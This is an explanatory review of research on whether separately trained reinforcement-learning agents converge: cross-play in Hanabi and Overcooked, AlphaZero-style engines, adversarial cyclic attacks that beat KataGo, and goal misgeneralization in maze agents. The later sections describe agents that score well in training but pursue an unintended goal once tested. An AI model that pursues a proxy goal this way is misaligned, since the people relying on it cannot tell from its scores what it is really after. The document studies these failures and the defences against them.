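Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and even then several incompatible policies may be equally good under its objective. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) point out both problems in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* and show that runs can agree in Hanabi without a list of symmetries.

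Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, in which each agent learns by PPO and treats its partner as part of the environment. Earlier studies had reported that agents trained this way scored well in self-play but very poorly with partners from other seeds, both in Hanabi and in Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs cook and serve soup in a shared kitchen. Forkel and colleagues increased the entropy bonus, which pushes the policy to spread its probability over more actions during training. After training, they made the agents always take their most probable action, which often recovered the points lost to the extra randomness.

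With a bonus weight of 0.05 in Hanabi, agents performed almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, and better in cross-play than with any earlier specialised method, including Other-Play. In Overcooked, cross-play performance could keep improving up to a weight of 0.50, whereas earlier studies had used at most 0.1 and sometimes as little as 0.005.

The entropy bonus counteracts symmetry breaking. If north's share rises from 25 to 28 per cent, the reward pushes it further up and the bonus pushes it back towards 25. Forkel and colleagues proved that when the bonus's weight is above some finite value, training leads from any starting policy to the same final policy, which treats symmetrical options alike. The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a tabular policy, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental. Forkel and colleagues trained five seeds at each of six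 weights in a test game with three actions, and the runs stopped breaking the symmetry between weights of 1.0 and 1.2.

Runs can also agree on a useless policy. In the landmark game, the only policy that treats all four landmarks alike is to name them at random. With a strong enough bonus, every run would learn that policy and score 25 per cent with any partner. Forkel and colleagues found that in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, once the bonus was strong enough for all seeds to converge to one policy, that policy was extremely poor.

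Wolski and colleagues used Yokai to test whether agreement between seeds predicts agreement between implementations of the same method. They trained agents with 22 implementations of Other-Play, using eight seeds for each. The implementations differed in details such as network type, learning-rate schedule and weight initialization. The researchers dropped 11 implementations because their agents scored too low in self-play.

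Among the other 11, cross-play averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same version (95 per cent interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between versions (4.75 to 4.94). So for Other-Play in this game, agents played about as well with partners from a different version of the program as with partners from a different seed of the same version. But one team made all the versions, and programs written by separate teams from a written description might differ more.

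### How far do seeds agree?

*PopGen*, by Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), includes a game that closely resembles the landmark example. Two agents move on a plane and earn a reward if they meet at one of four equally good landmarks. The researchers trained five groups of four self-play policies, each from its own seed, and recorded where each policy met its copy. On average, a group covered 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one group all four policies favoured the western one. Teiletche and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a few conventions, and attribute it to the fact that nothing in self-play makes seeds differ.

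However, policies that chose landmarks independently and with equal probability would produce almost the same result. Four such choices cover 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or 2.73, landmarks on average. Of the 20 policies, seven favoured west, six south, four east and three north, so 45 of the 190 pairs match. That is 24 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. In one group, all the policies chose west. The chance that at least one of five groups would agree completely is only about 8 per cent, but this is still weak evidence that the runs shared a preference.

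A researcher who trains a few seeds to get a varied set of partners will therefore often miss some conventions. If each run is equally likely to settle on any of the four landmarks, it takes 16 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of covering them all. This is one reason to use methods that train for diversity.

The Overcooked agents in the same study give better evidence of agreement. In each of 20 self-play policies, fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up between 68 and 96 per cent of the recorded cooking steps, while the share for serving soup rounded to zero. The agents earned a reward for each completed step, which may be why they all favoured the easy early ones. However, only 12 of the 20 policies regularly went on to start the pot cooking.

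Agents in a driving simulator were almost perfectly compatible. For *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston, then adapted it to Singapore by self-play on Singapore's map. A penalty kept the adapted policy close to the imitation policy. They repeated this with five seeds and tested every pairing at 19 points in training. Average success rates ranged from 87 to 94 per cent, and cross-play never differed from self-play by more than 0.3 percentage points. For two other pairs of cities, the largest difference was 0.5 points.

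Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to the shared starting policy and the penalty, which tie every run to the same human style of driving. This is plausible, but their cross-play test included only agents with that shared start, so it can't show whether agents trained from scratch would have clashed. The test may also have required little coordination. The median test scene had three vehicles, and even before adaptation, the Boston policy failed with a collision in only 3.9 per cent of its Singapore episodes.

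Agents trained with different seeds were compatible with each other, but their success rates fell when the other cars replayed recorded human journeys. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to expect other cars to respond to them, for example by giving way, which replayed cars cannot do.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, looked at which conventions Hanabi agents share across seeds when trained by off-belief learning instead of ordinary self-play. A level-1 agent trains as if all earlier moves had been random, so a hint carries only its literal content. A level-2 agent trains as if a level-1 agent had made the earlier moves, and so on up to level 5. Since every seed builds on the same literal reading of hints, some agreement is expected, and the results may not apply to self-play.

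Conventions were measured by comparing the actual failure rate of played cards with the rate predicted from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. When a level-5 agent played a card right after its partner had hinted the card's colour, the predicted failure rate was 41.1 per cent and the actual rate was 0.8 per cent. The gap of 40.3 percentage points suggests that both partners treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card.

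The convention works less well with a partner that doesn't share it. Level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves, and level-1 agents averaged 21.09, but a level-5 agent paired with a level-1 agent averaged 19.33. When the level-1 partner gave the colour hint and the level-5 agent responded with an immediate play, the play failed 13.3 per cent of the time.

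Agents from different seeds at the same level mostly agreed. In common situations, the standard deviation between seeds was 3 to 9 per cent of the gap, after allowing for sampling noise. The large differences all occurred in situations that accounted for less than 1 per cent of plays. In one of these, the gap at level 3 ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 percentage points depending on the seed. This is probably because rare situations have little effect on the score, so training does little to make runs handle them alike.

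### When runs diverge

Runs with equal scores can learn incompatible conventions only if the task allows several that work equally well. Runs will then often diverge unless something in the task or the learner favours one convention. That preference has to be strong for runs to match reliably. In the landmark game, if 70 per cent of runs choose north and 10 per cent choose each of the others, two runs make the same choice 52 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent choose north and the rest split evenly, two runs match 81 per cent of the time.

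A feature of the task helps separately trained agents agree only if the learner has a reason to use it. The tenth lever is easy to tell apart from the others, but a self-play agent can always rely on its copy to pull the same lever, so it has no reason to give up 0.1 of reward by choosing it. Other-Play provides a reason without changing the levers or their rewards. The best evidence that the learner matters in a complex game comes from Hanabi, where Forkel and colleagues greatly improved agreement between seeds by changing the entropy bonus without changing the rules.

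Runs can also diverge when one option is clearly better, as with the bandit learners that settled on a worse arm, but then their scores differ too. Cross-play is most useful when the runs' scores are equal. A high average cross-play score can still hide disagreements in rare situations, like those in Hanabi, because these situations come up too rarely to affect the average much.

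## Do separately trained Go and chess engines play alike and fail alike?

In a competitive game such as Go or chess, an engine doesn't need its opponent to share its conventions, so two separately trained engines can play very differently and both play well. They might still play alike, because the rules make some moves better than others. Several teams have trained engines from random weights by nearly the same method, so researchers can compare their playing styles and mistakes.

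### The AlphaZero recipe

The method comes from two programs by DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, and AlphaZero, a simpler version, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe how the chess version trains:

1. A neural network with random starting weights takes in a position. It outputs a probability P(a) for each move a, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).
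2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search, and the network evaluates that position.
3. The program plays whole games against itself, favouring the moves that the search tried most often. Added random noise keeps the games varied.
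4. The network trains on positions from recent games. It learns to predict the share of simulations that went to each move, π(a), and the result of the game, z, by minimising (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a) plus a small penalty on large weights.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network takes over the self-play.

In the usual form of the search rule, each step of a simulation takes the move with the highest

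Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through move a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. Looking ahead usually gives better moves than the network's raw probabilities, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate.

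### How separate are the engines?

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook reproduced AlphaZero's training method and trained a Go engine on about 20 million self-play games, using 2,000 graphics processors. An earlier prototype won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes Leela Zero as a volunteer project whose contributors donate computing time to replicate AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (2026) also lists a chess version, now called Leela Chess Zero. David Wu's Go engine, KataGo, uses the same method with many changes to speed up learning.

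These engines were trained separately, but they aren't fully independent. All of them copy DeepMind's published method. The Go engines also share a network type, the convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, reports that Leela Zero trained at various points on games from stronger ELF OpenGo networks, and that either program can run the other's networks. If the two play alike, it may be because Leela Zero learned from ELF OpenGo's games.

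KataGo differs more from the other engines because its network also learns to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game, and its input includes hand-designed features. Any habit or weakness that KataGo shares with ELF OpenGo is therefore better evidence of convergence than one shared by more similar engines.

### Which chess concepts come first?

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and scored each one for concepts such as king safety or whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the score from the activity of one layer of the network. If the formula works on new positions, that layer contains information about the concept. They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved at many points in training.

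Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In a second analysis, material, the total worth of a player's pieces, was the first concept to help predict the network's own value for a position, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and piece mobility began to help at about 32,000. Standard opening moves appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

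When McGrath and colleagues repeated the search for concepts on a second training run, the concepts developed in much the same way. This is good evidence that the seed had little effect on the overall course of learning, but it comes from only two runs with the same settings. The researchers note that the concepts would develop at different times if, for example, new networks took over self-play more or less often.

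As in hide-and-seek, part of the order of learning may follow from the game. A player can hardly judge whether an attack is worth sacrificing a knight without knowing what a knight is worth. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, saw a similar progression when he compared games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged material, while later copies differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

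### Equally good openings

The clearest difference between seeds appears in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which White's bishop attacks a black knight on the third move. Black can reply by advancing a pawn to challenge the bishop (3…a6) or by bringing out the other knight (3…Nf6, the Berlin defence). McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero with four seeds, and after a million steps the networks gave these probabilities:

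| Black's reply | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (3…Nf6) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn (3…a6) | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop (3…Bc5) | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Each of the four networks strongly prefers one of two replies, and they split evenly between them. The researchers did not find the split surprising, because there is no major difference between the two replies in chess theory. With only four runs, the share of all runs that would choose the Berlin defence could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent.

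The search rule could turn a small difference in a run's early estimates into such a strong preference for one defence. Suppose the network gives two replies equal probability, but the search values one of them 0.05 higher on the scale from −1 to 1. With c at 1.5, the setting Tian and colleagues chose for ELF OpenGo, 800 simulations would split about 70 to 30. If the network then learned to predict each split, the next search would divide its simulations 83 to 17, and the one after that 91 to 9. If the two values were equal, the search would reproduce whatever split the network already had. This calculation ignores the added noise and all other moves.

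The table gives the network's probabilities before any search, so the engines' actual moves might differ less. The difference harms neither engine, unlike a clash of conventions in a cooperative game.

Runs with different seeds differed less in how varied White's first move was. Entropy, which is highest when all moves are equally likely, fell from 4.32 bits at the start of training to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs, about as much variety as an even choice among seven or eight moves. Human first moves became more varied over time, with entropy rising from 0.33 bits in recorded games from before 1800, when nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

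AlphaZero nevertheless rediscovered much of what human players had found. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero found each of the 12 most popular human openings without learning from human games, and played them frequently during training. Finding an opening shows weaker agreement with human players than preferring it, because an engine that tries many openings early in training will come across most of the popular ones.

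### Do Go engines choose the same moves?

Tian and colleagues compared their main Go network's predicted moves with those played in 1,000 professional games. The match rate reached about 46 per cent after 125,000 training batches and then levelled off, but the network kept getting stronger. It drew level with the earlier prototype only after about a million batches and was winning 60 per cent of games against it by the end, so its later progress did not come from playing more like humans.

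Tian and colleagues also measured how often the prototype would have chosen the moves that the main network played during training. The two networks took longer to agree on the first 60 moves of a game than on later moves, partly because the main network had overfitted at the start. The level at which agreement settled also varied by stage of the game, which they attribute to the greater ambiguity of early moves. This fits the chess results, in which runs diverged over an opening choice with several good answers. However, the same team produced both networks, and the paper does not compare ELF OpenGo's openings with those of AlphaGo Zero or Leela Zero.

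### Weaknesses in common

AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo both had trouble with ladders, which human beginners learn early. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps escaping, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. Whether the group survives may depend on a single stone near the far edge. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders very late in training. When Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on positions from 100 games with ladders, it still made mistakes late in training, even with four times as much search.

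Researchers suspect that some Go engines misread ladders because of their convolutional networks, which are poorly suited to following a chain of events across the board and may instead memorise particular cases. KataGo's designer avoided the problem by marking, in the network's input, the stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) exposed a more serious weakness by training an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict replies during its search. The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early when KataGo played without search, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another adversary, which found a different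 one.

The second adversary uses what researchers call a cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would see the danger and save the group, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

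The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end home computers. The adversary wins by exploiting one specific mistake that KataGo makes, and it loses to human amateurs.

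### Does the attack work on other engines?

Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an agent that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against a superhuman engine by ordinary play. The rates probably understate the engines' weakness, because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's, so it kept facing moves it had not planned for.

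Results from human players support this reading, because a person can adapt to a new opponent. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help on a public server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the same attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two further engines, FineArt and Sai. These wins show that each engine has the weakness, but not whether it is equally severe in each.

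The details of the weakness can change even within one training run. An attack that worked on the latest KataGo network also worked on a copy from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on an earlier copy. Adversaries that learned to beat that earliest copy did poorly against the later ones. So engines can share a general weakness but differ in which positions trigger it.

### Attempts to repair it

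In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began winning again with a slightly different version of the attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one of those two, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, and KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. They trained this engine only on its own games, and it reached the level of top human players with a lot of search.

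Cyclic attacks beat all of these engines:

| Engine under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with added positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with added positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
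| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row involves a different adversary, and some adversaries trained for much longer than others, so the win rates don't rank the defences. The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of its games against KataGo at 512 simulations per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. KataGo had learned to beat every adversary from those rounds but was still vulnerable to new versions of the ring, which a human would find no harder to handle.

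Fixing one weakness doesn't rule out others. Another of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations. It got the network to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeated positions to block the recapture. The newest network they tested is from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

### Why do the engines share a blind spot?

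The Hanabi agents differed most between seeds in situations that rarely came up. Every engine in these tests got rings wrong, though rings may also rarely affect the result of a self-play game. If so, separate runs can make the same mistake even where training gives them little signal, since something they have in common can lead them to it. No one has reported training KataGo several times with only the seed changed and attacking each copy. But engines that differ in far more than their seed have the same weakness, so a new seed alone probably wouldn't remove it.

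One possible cause is that self-play rarely exposes the mistake. Both players use the same network, so if it misjudges a ring as safe, the opponent is unlikely to attack it. Early in ELF OpenGo's training, the network overestimated White's chances, which led Black to resign too soon and made the training games less varied. Tian and colleagues corrected for this by sampling equal numbers of wins for each side. A misjudged ring could persist in a similar way because the games that would correct the error rarely occur.

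The rarity of rings in training can explain why the engines started out with the weakness, but it doesn't fully explain why the weakness was so hard to remove. After training on added positions with rings, KataGo learned to defend against the original attack, so the network can learn about them. But even after nine rounds of attacks, it did not learn a general rule that covered new shapes.

A second possible cause is the convolutional network. KataGo's developer suggested that this kind of network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. The vision transformer was a direct test of this idea, and it also lost to cyclic attacks. At 512 simulations, it lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo's convolutional network. That result makes it less likely that the two kinds of network have similar-looking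 but unrelated weaknesses.

The test rules out convolution as a necessary cause, but other aspects of the network's design could still matter. Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem. They also cite a study in which a convolutional-transformer hybrid was more robust than a similar-sized convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, though still vulnerable, so architecture may affect how severe the weakness is. Nobody in these studies ran the equivalent test for ladders, so convolution remains only a suspected cause of that weakness.

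The remaining possible cause is the training method, which all these engines share, including the transformer. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an engine that plays only opponents of equal strength may stop exploring and settle on a flawed way of judging groups. This overlaps with the first explanation, since the mistake does little harm in self-play. But their experiments changed the network and the training positions while keeping the basic method, so they can't show whether the fault comes from self-play or from a more general limit on what neural networks learn.

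To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the training method but keep the network architecture. They could train the same convolutional network against a varied population of opponents, without adding cyclic positions by hand, and then train new adversaries against it with the same amount of computing as before. If cyclic attacks stopped working, self-play against copies would be the likely cause of the weakness. If they still worked, a more general limit would be more plausible, though the population might also have lacked an opponent that attacks rings. Researchers could check for that by counting how often rings appeared in the training games and how often an opponent captured them.

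## Do agents with equal training scores pursue the same goal in new situations?

The Go engines' trouble with rings became obvious only when an adversary steered games into positions that self-play rarely reaches. An agent's goal can stay hidden in a similar way. The door-seeking and corner-seeking agents in the first maze looked alike until a tester moved the green door.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested trained agents after moving the objects they had been rewarded for reaching. In the video game CoinRun, the player gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still ran competently to the end and mostly ignored the coin. In a maze game, an agent playing a mouse had always found cheese in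 the top-right corner during training, and it kept going to that corner after the cheese was moved.

In a third test, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so position gave it no clue. It then faced mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, so these agents seemed to favour colour over shape.

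### How little the training score reveals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a good score is weak evidence that an agent has learned the right goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose reward there while perfectly pursuing the wrong goal. A maze with the cheese in the usual corner isn't distinguishing, but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are.

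Suppose that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and that returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best score can therefore produce this agent whenever α ≤ ε. If one maze in a hundred has its cheese outside the corner, ignoring the cheese lowers the average score by at most 0.01. This is less than the spread between seeds, even for the fairly steady offline agents in "Beyond Success Rates".

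The number of distinguishing levels an agent needs depends on the task. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze, agents learned to go to the cheese only when about 10 per cent of the training mazes had it outside the corner. When a dish, rather than the corner, marked the cheese's usual place, 1 per cent was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels.

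A designer can also pick the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. For an agent that ignores the cheese, these are the distinguishing levels. With this method, 1 per cent was enough in the corner maze too. But the method relies on a good estimate of the best possible return. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one version did worse than training on random levels because its estimates were poor.

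These results are averages over seeds, so an intermediate average may come from a mix of agents that always take the cheese and agents that never do.

### A hundred agents in a smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the yellow-line experiment with enough runs to see such a mixture. They began with the original program and found a flaw in the test. The game draws a 512 by 512 pixel image but shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking the image erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent often went to the gem when it could not have seen the red line.

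The researchers therefore built a simpler version with a 5-by-5 maze, pure colours, and objects large enough to stay recognizable when the image is shrunk. The maze has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and was then tested on the same 1,000 new mazes.

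An agent's behavioural goal was measured by recording which object it reached first and how long it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps on average and a random one about 96, so an agent that takes nearly 96 steps has lost its skill.

Even a competent agent sometimes steps on an object by accident. To find out how often, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore treat 80 per cent, not 100, as a full preference. If an agent heads for the gem in a share q of the mazes and for the line in the rest, it should reach the gem first in about

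0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

of them. An agent that reaches the gem first 65 per cent of the time would be heading for it in about three quarters of the mazes.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the 100 agents with a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but were just as competent. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most navigated as well as before. With a blue line, some no longer navigated well.

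Agents that pursue the same goal in one test can therefore pursue different goals in another. Someone who had tested them only with the red line would have concluded that nearly every seed leads to the same goal.

### Red, green and blue

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the green-line result by how the agent receives colour, since learning to look for yellow can't account for it. A digital image is three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. A yellow pixel has high numbers in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and it earns the same reward either way.

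The consequences are easiest to follow on a black background, where an object is invisible in any channel in which its number is zero:

| Test | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | both visible | only the gem visible |
| Green line or yellow gem | only the gem visible | both visible |
| Red line or green line | only the red line visible | only the green line visible |

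An agent that uses the green channel should choose the yellow gem over a red line, because only the gem is visible in that channel. It should choose a green line over the yellow gem, because the two look equally bright in that channel and the line has the familiar shape. An observer who saw only the first choice might think that the agent was choosing by colour and not shape.

The original mazes had textured backgrounds, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is why the red line didn't split the agents as the green one did. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the two tests gave much more similar results. Given a choice between a red and a green line, the new agents divided roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference and had presumably learned to use both channels.

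If the explanation is right, agents that choose the green line over the red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to, but an agent's choice between the two lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation between agents in the gem test (R² = 0.56). Test noise is too small to explain the rest, because over 1,000 mazes the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Fitting a linear model to a relationship that may be curved could explain some of it. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as colour.

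Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one colour channel, and they expected all the agents to generalize alike. But when given a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers say they can't explain why. In some tests with a red line and a green or blue line, agents reached the red line first more than 80 per cent of the time. They seem to have avoided the other line, perhaps because they took it for a wall. An agent that avoids anything bright in the green channel would also avoid a yellow line, which might explain the split, though this is only a guess.

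### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels, so agents can find it in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair. Only agent 439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. The gem is visible in the blue channel and the yellow line is not, so agent 439 may have relied on blue alone.

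The estimated rate of 1 in 512 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 2 per cent chance of getting at least one like this, and would need to train about 1,530 for a 95 per cent chance.

The researchers also looked for unusual agents by sorting and clustering them on 22 measurements each. Such a search will nearly always find some agent that is extreme in some way, so it is less surprising that an outlier turned up, but 1,000 mazes are enough to show that agent 439's preference was not test noise. Other outliers were less interesting as evidence about goals. Agent 2875, for instance, showed a loss of skill, doing worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

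These results all come from a workshop paper on a toy task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully. They also suggest that much larger models could contain similar outliers, but this is untested.

### Training on one goal and then another

The seed is only one part of an agent's history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when an agent trains on two goals in turn. Their agents move through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent on eight different second goals, for a total of 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained in mazes with a second object that earned no reward.

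Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never been goals. The agents' choices might have been haphazard, since training had never rewarded a choice between two such objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

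where σ is the sigmoid function from the bandit example. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores picked the object that the agent chose more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. Twenty-four numbers per agent therefore summarize its 276 sets of choices quite well.

Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the second goal's new feature gained less. After training on a red cross, an agent that had first learned to seek another red object valued crosses much less than an agent that had started with the cross. Reversing the order of the goals could change the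 final preferences considerably if they shared a feature, but made little difference if they didn't.

### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young's "latent policy gradient" model reproduces these effects without simulating the neural network. It describes an agent by ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, which together determine the value v of each object. The predicted chance of reaching a lone goal object is P = σ(v), and each stage of training moves the ten numbers uphill on

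J = P + τ × h(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is an entropy bonus, like the one in the Hanabi experiments, and it keeps the model from predicting perfect success. The slope of J with respect to v is

(1 − τv) × P(1 − P)

so v stops rising at 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43 and a success rate of about 81 per cent.

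A stripped-down version shows where the effects come from. Suppose that an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value, that both start at zero, and that training raises the two equally until the goal's value reaches 1.4:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
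| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

In the second row, blue and diamond both keep their value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.70 when the second stage begins. Only 0.70 remains to be gained, and red gains half of that, which leaves cross with 0.35. Reversing the order swaps the values of the two shapes.

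The full model also has a table of fitted numbers that lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It fits 57 numbers in total, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by how far the predicted choice frequencies were from the real ones (the KL divergence, zero for a perfect prediction). On training sequences not used for fitting, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for predicting every outcome equally often. A version given only the last goal had an error of 0.207, so the earlier goal clearly matters. But a version given both goals without their order scored 0.155, almost as good as the full model. Order does affect preferences, but it explains little of their overall variation.

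### One seed for each agent

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, arguing that the many similar training sequences serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. Their argument is reasonable for averages, because the effects of individual seeds tend to cancel out over many sequences. But this design can't show how much two agents with the same training history would differ, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that the difference could be large.

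The 96 two-stage agents are not fully independent, because they descend from only 12 first-stage agents. If one of those 12 developed an unusual preference by chance, all eight of its descendants started with it. Some of the model's remaining error may also come from random variation between seeds, which a researcher could check by training a few of the sequences twenty times each with different seeds.

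### Colour or shape?

Differences in what the agents could see explain much of the apparent conflict between the two maze studies that used few seeds per setting. Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, whereas Brown and Young found that shape usually had more influence than colour. In the largest of the original mazes, each square was only two or three pixels across, which left little room for a shape, and the red line was often missing altogether. Brown and Young drew each object on a 16-by-16 pixel grid.

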